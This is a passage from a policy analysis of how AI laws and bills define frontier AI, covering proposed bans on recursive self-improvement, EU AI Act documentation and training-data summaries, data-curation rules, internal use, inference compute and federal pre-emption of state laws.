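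In November Casar called for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI (recursive self-improvement), as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Such a ban would not need a list of techniques or a compute threshold, but it would need a way to tell whether AI or a person is doing the building.

The public descriptions of the September bill suggest different answers. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar wanted to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes a process in which models build more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Neither phrase is statutory language, but each could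 become a definition, and they give different results:

| How a developer makes the next model | AI works "instead of humans" | AI works "without human input" |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the training code and engineers review it | Arguable | No |
| AI generates training data and scores answers | Arguable | No |
| AI invents and tests an optimiser, and an engineer approves it | Probably | No |
| AI designs and trains the model after a manager approves the budget | Yes | Arguable |
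| AI does all of this and nobody approves anything | Yes | Yes |

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a test based on who writes the code would cover all of them. Many developers also train on synthetic data, so the phrase "instead of humans" could cover developers well beyond the frontier. A ban on AI that works "without human input" would be too narrow, because a developer could comply by having someone press a button before each run, even if that person did not understand what the AI had done.

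The word "capacity" would widen the ban further because it describes what a model can do rather than how people use it. The ban might cover a customer-service chatbot if its underlying model could also run machine-learning experiments. Reason makes a related criticism of the September bill, saying that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

A definition of this kind also treats identical techniques differently. The ban may apply to the 30% optimiser if an AI agent invents it, but not if an engineer does. Under the MIRI draft, the inventor makes no difference. There is still a case for the distinction, because AI agents can run experiments faster than people can check them, and legislators may care more about losing oversight than about any one invention. But then the definition should be based on oversight. It could require a named person to approve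 each change to the next model's training, with enough time and information to reject it.

Other proposals would slow the process without banning it. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Casar replied that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful to control. In September, Representative Ro Khanna had announced a bill that would temporarily ban recursive AI (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026). Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, finds a temporary pause easier to defend and opposes a permanent ban that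 only one country adopts.

A waiting period is easier to enforce than a ban because it starts on a date that a regulator can check. The rule must still define what counts as using a model to build its successor. Read literally, that includes an engineer asking the new model to fix one bug in the training code, which would happen within hours at a laboratory where AI writes most of the code. The rule could apply only when the model does more than a certain share of research tasks, but legislators would first need to know the current share. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how far AI is taking over its own development.

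## Rules on documenting methods and curating data

Several laws already in force mention architectures, training techniques and data curation, but mostly just require developers to describe them. The fullest list is in *Annex XI* of the European Union's AI Act, which sets out what the developer of a general-purpose model must document.

### What Annex XI requires

The first part of the annex applies to all general-purpose models, with the detail depending on a model's size and risk. It starts with a general description, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, distribution, licence, and types of input and output. It also includes "the architecture and number of parameters". The developer must then describe in more detail:

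- the tools and instructions that other companies need to build the model into their own systems
- the design of the model and its training, including "training methodologies and techniques", the main choices and the reasons for them
- the data for training, testing and validation, including its origin, how the developer selected it, and "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)"
- the training compute and training time
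- the energy consumption

Some of the wording is easy to misread. The developer must explain what the model is "designed to optimise for", which means the goal of training, such as predicting the next token, and not the optimiser. It must also explain "the relevance of the different parameters". This presumably means the main design settings rather than the weights, because no one can explain what each of Beam's 501.3 billion weights does, so nobody could comply.

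The second part applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers must also describe their evaluations, adversarial testing, any changes made by alignment and fine-tuning, and the "system architecture". Here "architecture" means how the software components fit together, so the annex uses the word in two senses.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office started enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act but left Annex XI unchanged.

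The amendments added a list of techniques in Annex XIV. It has codes for expert systems and search, for machine learning on several types of data, and for generative AI, much like the list that legislators removed from the definition of AI. The codes are used only to record which kinds of high-risk system a certification body is qualified to assess. Any new technique can be listed under the code for "other emerging AI technologies".

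### Who receives the documentation

Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its *Model Documentation Form* shows who is meant to receive each item. The last column of the table lists what a separate public summary must contain.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
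|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range | No |
| Training techniques and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No | Sources only |
| Data curation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for copyright and illegal content |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No | One of three ranges |
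| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |

The developer must have the documentation ready when it releases the model, but officials see it only if the AI Office asks. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and can ask only for what is strictly necessary. It therefore doesn't automatically collect developers' methods.

Downstream companies, which build the model into their own products, must receive the information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The list includes the architecture and curation methods but not the training techniques. This makes sense, because a company building a recruitment tool needs to know whether the data might make the tool biased, but has little use for the name of the optimiser. Annex XII also requires developers to give these companies the "number of parameters", but the form falls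 short of this by giving them only a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, so a downstream company could reasonably ask for the number.

Annex XI does not mention optimisers, but an optimiser is a training technique in any ordinary sense. The form's sample answer describes training with "gradient-based optimization via the Adam optimizer", which suggests the Commission expects developers to name the optimiser. A developer that used AdamW should therefore be ready to tell the AI Office that it did, but doesn't have to tell its customers or the public.

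The developer may not have to say much more than that. The form recommends 400 words for the whole training process, which leaves little room for settings such as the learning rate, even though these can matter more than the choice of optimiser. A developer with a secret new optimiser might describe it only as "gradient-based". The AI Office could object that the optimiser was a key design choice, and it can ask for additional information.

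Some developers don't have to prepare this documentation. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) explains that models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if their weights, architecture and usage information are public and they don't pose systemic risk. Those conditions don't include publishing the training method. The K2 Team chose to publish its data and code, but another developer could qualify for the exemption without disclosing which optimiser it used.

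### The public summary of training data

The AI Act also requires developers, including those of open-source models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's form. The summary covers every stage from pre-training to post-training, so how a developer classifies mid-training doesn't matter here either.

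The amount of detail depends on the source of the data:

- **Public datasets.** The developer must name any that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for one modality, such as text or images.
- **Private datasets.** For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to say that it has such licences and which modalities they cover. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
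- **Scraped websites.** It must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- **User data.** It must describe the services that the data came from.
- **Synthetic data.** It must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and describe any others.
- **Everything else.** It must describe other sources, such as data from paid human experts.

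The synthetic-data category includes feedback from one model that is used to help train another by reinforcement learning. New York's repealed definition of distillation probably did not cover such feedback.

The template does not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them. It also leaves out a customer's data when the developer uses it to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. The synthetic-data category excludes using a model "to clean or enrich data", for example by writing captions for images. A developer that uses a model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose could call this enrichment and leave the rewritten pages out of the category. The Commission could reply that the category is meant to cover such pages, because the new model trains directly on the other model's output.

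The most important omission is data selection. Developers must describe in general terms how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, but not how they select data "to increase the capability of the model" or in what proportions they mix their sources. The Commission left these details out to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Readers can therefore learn where the data came from, but very little about how developers curated it.

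The size ranges are also too broad to help much. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was in the same range as GPT-5.5.

### Who has published a summary

Leading developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and found none for the main models of OpenAI, Google or xAI. The prospect of enforcement probably changed this. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* is dated 23 July 2026 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated 29 July 2026, days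 before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, listed 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and ByteDance. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, 14 of them from Google. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some may exist but not have been found, because there is no central register.

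AIAL gave its highest grades to small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's language models mostly got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's mostly got C and D+. The graders are campaigning for more disclosure, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) supports their criticism. Where the template requires a list of domain names, OpenAI describes types of site, such as "legal and government resources". The template has only "yes" and "no" boxes for licensing agreements with rights holders, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other".

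The list of public datasets looks incomplete too. OpenAI says it used public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but the only one it names is Common Crawl, as a source of text. A developer can leave out every image dataset only if none exceeds 3% of its public image data. It would need at least 34 of them, because 33 at 3% each make only 99%. The same is true of video and audio. OpenAI may have used that many, but it doesn't say so in the summary.

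The summary gives more detail about synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources and says that other internal and third-party models also generated data. It says little about curation except that OpenAI filtered the data for quality and safety and removed duplicates and some personal information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

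### Rules on the curation itself

Some laws also regulate how developers prepare data. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that banks use to assess creditworthiness. It requires suitable practices for "data-preparation processing operations, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Developers must also examine their data for bias and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

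The words "such as" make the list open, so it can cover deduplication, mixing and ordering even though it doesn't name them. Article 10 does not prescribe a method for any operation. For example, a bank may clean its loan records however it likes, provided the result suits the system's purpose.

The article does depend on method in one respect. Its rules apply to training, validation and testing data if a developer trains a model, but only to testing data if the system involves no training, as with an expert system. A bank that builds its system on someone else's language model will find the rules harder to follow, because it can't inspect trillions of training tokens that it never received. This is one reason for Annex XII to include a description of how the training data was curated in the information given to downstream companies.

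Article 10 is law but does not apply yet. The July amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Since 2 December 2026, another part of the same amendments has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not taken reasonable safety measures. A recital lists "data cleaning" as an example of such a measure, along with refusal training and content filters. Because the ban depends on what the system produces and how well the developer has guarded against it, it can be applied without a precise definition of "data cleaning".

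China regulates training data more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to "pre-training, optimisation training" and other processing of training data. "Optimisation training" is a literal translation of the Chinese term for fine-tuning and does not refer specifically to optimisers. Providers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and take effective steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. They must also write clear rules for people who label data. During an inspection, officials can require providers to explain the data's sources, scale, types and labelling rules, and how the algorithm works.

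A Chinese national standard on the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so it is not binding in itself, although Chinese regulators often rely on such standards when they assess services. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee says developers should sample a source before collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. They should then filter the data they keep with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The document counts some political content as harmful, such as incitement to subvert state power, so rules on data curation can also serve as censorship.

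### California's definition of training

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a summary of their training datasets, including whether they did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" and why. It covers systems released or substantially modified since January 2022.

Under AB 2013, training a system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning" by the developer. A developer must therefore describe its test questions as well as the data the model learned from, even though testing is not training in the usual technical sense. Annex XI also covers testing data, but mentions it separately and does not redefine "training".

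The law also requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, which it defines as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition fits a hospital that generates artificial patient records resembling its real ones. It fits less well when a language model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, because it isn't obvious what the seed data is.

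The next table compares how these laws describe curation and whether each description covers using a classifier to select the most instructive web pages.

| Text | Description of curation | Does it include the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Curation methods, with cleaning and filtering as examples | Yes |
| EU public summary | Only measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content | No |
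| Article 10 | Data preparation, with six examples | Probably, since the list is open |
| Chinese interim measures | Processing of training data | Yes |
| AB 2013 | Cleaning, processing or other modification | Probably, as processing |

The Model Documentation Form defines curation even more broadly, as turning the acquired data into training data. Its examples include tokenising and back-translation (translating text into another language and back to reword it). Back-translation generates new text, so its output could also count as synthetic data. The MIRI draft instead lists curation, data generation and tokenisers separately.

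### Why a loose definition costs less in a disclosure rule

Suppose a developer wants to change its tokeniser but doesn't know whether this counts as data curation. Under a disclosure rule, it can make the change and add a sentence about it to its documentation. If the law prohibited unapproved changes to curation, the safe choice would be to keep the old tokeniser. The developer can correct its documentation if a regulator disagrees, but it can't easily recover months of delayed research.

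How broadly a law should define training depends on the law's purpose. California's AB 2013 counts tests as training, which means a little extra paperwork. In a law that paused training, the same definition would stop developers from testing their existing models for dangerous abilities, and a pause should leave time for that testing.

Loose wording causes a different problem in disclosure rules. A developer can give an answer so general that it is useless, and the regulator will find it hard to prove a violation. A disclosure rule can therefore define "curation" broadly, but it should specify exactly how much detail developers must give. The 3% and 10% rules in the EU template do this well, and without them outsiders could not question OpenAI's summary.

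### Trade secrets

Developers object that these rules make them give away valuable secrets. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* reports that they have become more reluctant to disclose training data as competition has increased. The concern is reasonable because, given Patel and Han's results on the value of better data, a good method for selecting data could be worth more to a competitor than a new optimiser. xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation.

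The EU's main answer is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Officials must keep the documentation they receive confidential and protect it against cyberattacks, and the public summary leaves out most of the valuable information. This approach depends on officials keeping the secrets safe, but a leak would do limited damage because 400 words on training are not enough to reproduce a model. The MIRI draft would carry a much greater risk, since foreign inspectors would see all the code. AB 2013 has no confidential channel, so competitors can read anything a developer discloses under it.

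Blankvoort and colleagues also reply that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what small teams have already done. This is a good answer to complaints about cost but a weaker one to complaints about secrecy, because many of those small teams publish their data anyway and have little to hide.

Mishcon de Reya expects rights holders to make the opposite complaint, that the summaries are too general to show whether a developer used their work. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular website, but this is voluntary. Making these answers compulsory would help rights holders more than a longer public summary would, and it would reveal less to competitors, who would not see the whole list of scraped websites.

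## Where development begins and ends: research, internal use and inference

Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate development, but few specify when it starts or ends. A company may test an architecture on small models long before it trains anything it would sell, and it may use a finished model internally for months before releasing it. In the United States, the meaning of "development" could also determine which laws states can pass.

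### Experiments before the main training run

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and including all later work by the same provider.

Neither rule covers Reflection's ladder of small test models. The exclusion applies because Reflection built them for research. They are also not part of Beam's life cycle because they came before the large run that produced Beam. The two rules can lead to different results in other cases, since the exclusion depends on what a company does with a model and the life cycle depends on which run produced it.

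Suppose a developer tests a new architecture by training a model with 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. The exclusion applies while the model stays in the laboratory. If the developer later publishes the model so that other researchers can study the architecture, the exclusion ends and the model probably becomes a general-purpose model with its own life cycle. The developer must then document how it curated the training data, even though it trained the model as an experiment.

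The exclusion is harder to apply to a full-sized prototype. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to find out whether an architecture works at scale, and never intends to release the result, the exclusion seems to apply however capable the model is. Yet the Act expects developers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The most sensible reading is that a developer has duties only if it plans to release the model, and that those duties begin at the start of the run. But a company that decides to release the model after seeing the results will already have missed the notification deadline.

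Some developers also build a large model by copying a small model's trained weights into a bigger network and continuing to train it. The experimental run that trained the small model then becomes part of the larger model's development. Its compute counts towards the larger model's total, but the word "large" suggests that the life cycle begins only with the second run.

US texts have no general exclusion for research and rely on size instead. A series of small models of increasing size falls far below 10²⁶ operations, so its purpose doesn't matter. A full-sized prototype above that threshold would make its owner a frontier developer under California's SB 53. The prototype's status is less certain under the FRONTIER bill, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, which defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A prototype that nobody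 has used arguably doesn't meet that definition. But a court would probably reject that reading, because it would also exclude every model still in training, and the bill elsewhere lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development.

Research is harder to distinguish from release when outsiders test a model. Under the bill, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. Giving it to an independent laboratory to look for dangerous abilities clearly falls within this exception. A trial with 10,000 volunteers, who use the model for their own work while the company studies their conversations, could count as either evaluation or deployment. The AI Act is stricter because its exclusion for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

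### Internal use before release

A developer can use an unreleased model for a great deal of work, including research on its next model. A law that applies only from release wouldn't cover this internal use. SB 53 covers some of it by requiring large developers to consider catastrophic risk before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define that word.

The FRONTIER bill goes further, but its duties depend on the developer's size:

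| Developer | Duties on internal use |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large (revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years) | Also explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and send officials a summary of the risks, normally every three months |
| Very large (revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years) | Also have a licensed outside organisation assess the risks at least every six months |

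The public learns less than officials do. The bill requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and deployment means making the model available to a third party. A company could use a model internally for a year without publishing a report.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the bill developed, also covers internal use and includes a confidential channel for reporting the risks. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this channel as an addition to the state laws, but SB 53 already requires large developers to send summaries of these risks to California's emergency services office.

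Under a recital in the EU AI Act, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose an unreleased model writes most of the training code for its successor. The developer would call this internal research, but the Commission could answer that it is essential to the company's next product. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites work by Pistillo concluding that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for the day-to-day running of a model.

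### Compute spent after training

Running a model for longer can make it more useful without changing its parameters. It can write out more steps of reasoning, or attempt a task many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This helps only if there is a way to check which answer is right, such as a test suite for program code.

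Ansari argues in a September 2026 paper that laws built on training compute miss the capability that comes from inference compute. Ansari compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and a non-statutory UK code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. The sample is small and includes only one law in force, but the main US texts fit the pattern. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER bill mentions inference in its rule on counting compute.

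The gap is slightly narrower than the comparison suggests, because compute counts include some of the inference that developers do for training. But no threshold counts the compute spent on answering users' questions or doing a company's own work.

It is uncertain how much capability this gap leaves uncovered. Ansari suggests that a task requiring 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute for inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the trade-off must vary by task, because extra attempts help little when nobody can check the answers. Ansari also says it is false that training compute determines capability at the frontier. That is too strong if it means that training compute matters little, since Mertens and colleagues found that it explained most of the performance at the frontier. However, their data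 ended in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had made a broader version of the argument. Frontier laws rested on the assumption that developers would improve their models mainly by pre-training on more data with more compute. Caputo thought this approach might be ending, partly because the world's supply of text is limited, and that companies would turn to other methods, including having models reason at the time of use. More companies might then reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer rely on knowing in advance which few to watch.

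Beam's long reinforcement learning supports part of this, but the law has also adapted. Caputo doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute could cover reasoning models without being stretched quite far. Months later the Commission stretched it to include reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, so much of what worried Caputo now counts towards the EU threshold, though the compute those models use while reasoning does not.

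### The case for leaving inference out

The best reason not to add inference to a compute threshold is that the total would mostly measure popularity. Training takes about 6ND operations and inference about 2N for each token, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed

6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens, whatever its size. For Beam's pre-training this is about 71 trillion tokens. A service with 10 million daily users, each using 20,000 tokens a day, would get there in a year. A weak chatbot with many users could therefore cross a threshold that a dangerous model with one user never approached.

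Counting each task separately avoids that problem but makes the compute totals very small. An agent that used a billion tokens of Beam's output on a single job would need about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 70,000 times less than pre-training. A limit low enough to cover that job would also cover a great deal of harmless work, and a user could avoid it by splitting the job into smaller ones.

Enforcing rules on inference would also affect different people than enforcing rules on training. A training run is a long computation by one identifiable company, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of requests, many sent by other programs. Ansari notes that checking these requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not. Caputo credits the older rules with placing the burden on a few large companies and keeping it off users.

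Ansari's own ratings give mixed support to regulating inference. The paper lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and finds that the technology needed for 15 is already in commercial use. This shows that products exist, but not that they would work well enough for a regulator. The ratings assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill. No mechanism was adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can run it where no provider sees the requests. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five.

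A law can take account of inference without counting it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk should adjust the compute a model uses at test time when they evaluate it, so that tests don't understate what it can do. The FRONTIER bill could have a similar effect, because its term "substantial modification" covers deployment changes that call for a new risk assessment. Letting a released model reason for 100 times as long could easily qualify, and the developer would then have to publish a new report. This puts the duty on the company that offers the longer reasoning, without requiring anyone to read users' requests.

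It would not cover a customer who builds software that makes thousands of attempts with an ordinary model. MIRI's definition of training methods excludes prompting, so it does not cover that customer either.

### Development as a boundary between federal and state law

A broad definition of development extends a safety law to more of what companies do, but in a federal law that overrides state laws (pre-emption), it leaves states less power to regulate. Two federal texts differ on where development begins and ends.

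Section 121 of the draft Great American AI Act would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, it would leave in place laws of general applicability, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The clause would expire after three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft raises important questions about where development ends and deployment begins.

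Whether states can regulate a company's internal use of an unreleased model depends on the scope of the exception. In the sponsors' summary, the exception protects state laws on "use", which could include internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as covering "post-deployment activities", including use, and an unreleased model hasn't been deployed. California could keep its rules on internal use under the first description but would probably lose them under the second.

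The FRONTIER bill doesn't define where development begins or ends. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (July 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it would block them, because California could argue that duties already in force are not new. But the clause also bars states from "enforcing" such laws, which would be strange if it applied only to future ones.

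The bill also preserves four kinds of state law: general laws, rules on the use or deployment of AI systems, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Unlike the exception for laws protecting minors, the exception for rules on use or deployment applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release".

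### A law that requires retraining

Suppose a state requires companies to retrain the model behind any chatbot that gives minors sexual content or encourages them to harm themselves, until the chatbot stops doing so. The law concerns products already in use, but it requires companies to change the model's parameters.

Under the June draft, the company would argue that retraining is development and that the law regulates it specifically. The state would argue that the law applies because the company offers the chatbot to children, and that retraining is only the remedy. The Future of Privacy Forum uses a similar case to show where the line becomes hard to draw. The company probably has the better argument if the statute names retraining. If the statute only forbids offering minors a chatbot that behaves this way, the state does, even when retraining is the only practical way to comply. The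 state could therefore avoid much of the clause by regulating the chatbot's behaviour without naming a training method.

Under the Commission's life-cycle concept, retraining after release is still part of developing the same model. If a US court adopted that concept, development would continue for as long as the company kept updating the model. If the court instead treated everything after release as deployment, the state could order almost any change once the product was on sale, but could not order those changes before then.

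The case is much easier under the FRONTIER bill. The bill doesn't bar an order to retrain, because such an order isn't disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Even if a court found some overlap, the exception for minors would save the law.

A similar law protecting adults would probably survive too, though less certainly. It would fail the condition in the exception for rules on use, because it imposes a training duty on a developer. That shouldn't matter, since the law falls outside the three barred areas and needs no exception. But a company might persuade a court that the condition shows Congress meant to keep states out of training altogether.

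| State law | June draft | FRONTIER bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a chatbot to protect minors | Probably barred if the law names retraining | Allowed |
| Don't offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Retrain a chatbot to protect adults | Probably barred if the law names retraining | Probably allowed |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Barred for three years | Barred, with no expiry date |
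| Publish a summary of training data | Barred, according to Trahan's office | Probably allowed |

The last row concerns California's AB 2013. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office listed it among the laws the June draft would override. The FRONTIER bill covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, while AB 2013 requires a description of data sets regardless of risk.

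Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a real bill that would have mixed these categories, Utah's HB 286, which failed in the state senate this year. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and, for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach, publish a child protection plan. Section 9 would bar the first two duties and preserve the third. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. He was also among 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June against the draft's three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to attack state measures.

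### Where the two texts stand

Neither text is law. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The sponsors then split it into separate bills, according to Saxena. The FRONTIER bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

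On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that changes the pre-emption clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate.

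People sometimes confuse the two clauses in public debate. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia criticised a three-year provision, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) places the provision in what it calls the Frontier AI Act. The three-year limit is in the June draft. The July bill has no expiry date, so his objection would apply more strongly to it, although it overrides fewer laws.

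At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products and leave companies unsure which rules apply. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts. A floor is closer to Butler's position and would not give Schruers a single national rule.

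A floor would leave the retraining law in place, since the bill has no weaker federal version to compare with it. For other laws, someone would have to decide which version protects people more, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who. Some comparisons are easy. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and the July bill gives them 72 hours, so the federal deadline would replace California's. But a state might require reports within 24 hours from large developers only, while the federal rule gave every frontier developer 72 hours. The state deadline would be shorter but apply to fewer developers, so a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

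## Choosing a definition and keeping it current

If legislators don't want to rely on compute or named methods, their main alternatives are to define frontier AI by what a model can do or by the size of the company that makes it.

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) gave California's working group on frontier AI four criteria for judging a definition. It should track the risk the law addresses, be hard to circumvent, be clear enough for companies to predict whether the law applies to them, and stay accurate over time or be easy to update. The working group had already asked in its draft how early a developer can apply a definition and whether outsiders can check the result. The table applies all six criteria.

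| Criterion | Compute | Methods | Capability | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Fairly well, but poorly for distilled or specialised models | Poorly, because weak and strong models share methods | Best of the four | Poorly |
| Resists circumvention | Fairly well, depending on what counts | Poorly if the list names specific techniques | Well, if the developer doesn't control the tests | Well, if affiliates count |
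| Clear | Yes, except near the threshold | Only if the terms are narrow | Seldom | Yes |
| Flexible | No, someone must update it | Only if the list is open | Yes | Partly |
| Applies before training | Yes | Yes | Only as a forecast | Yes |
| Outsiders can check it | Partly, from chip records | Hardly, without the code | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, from accounts |

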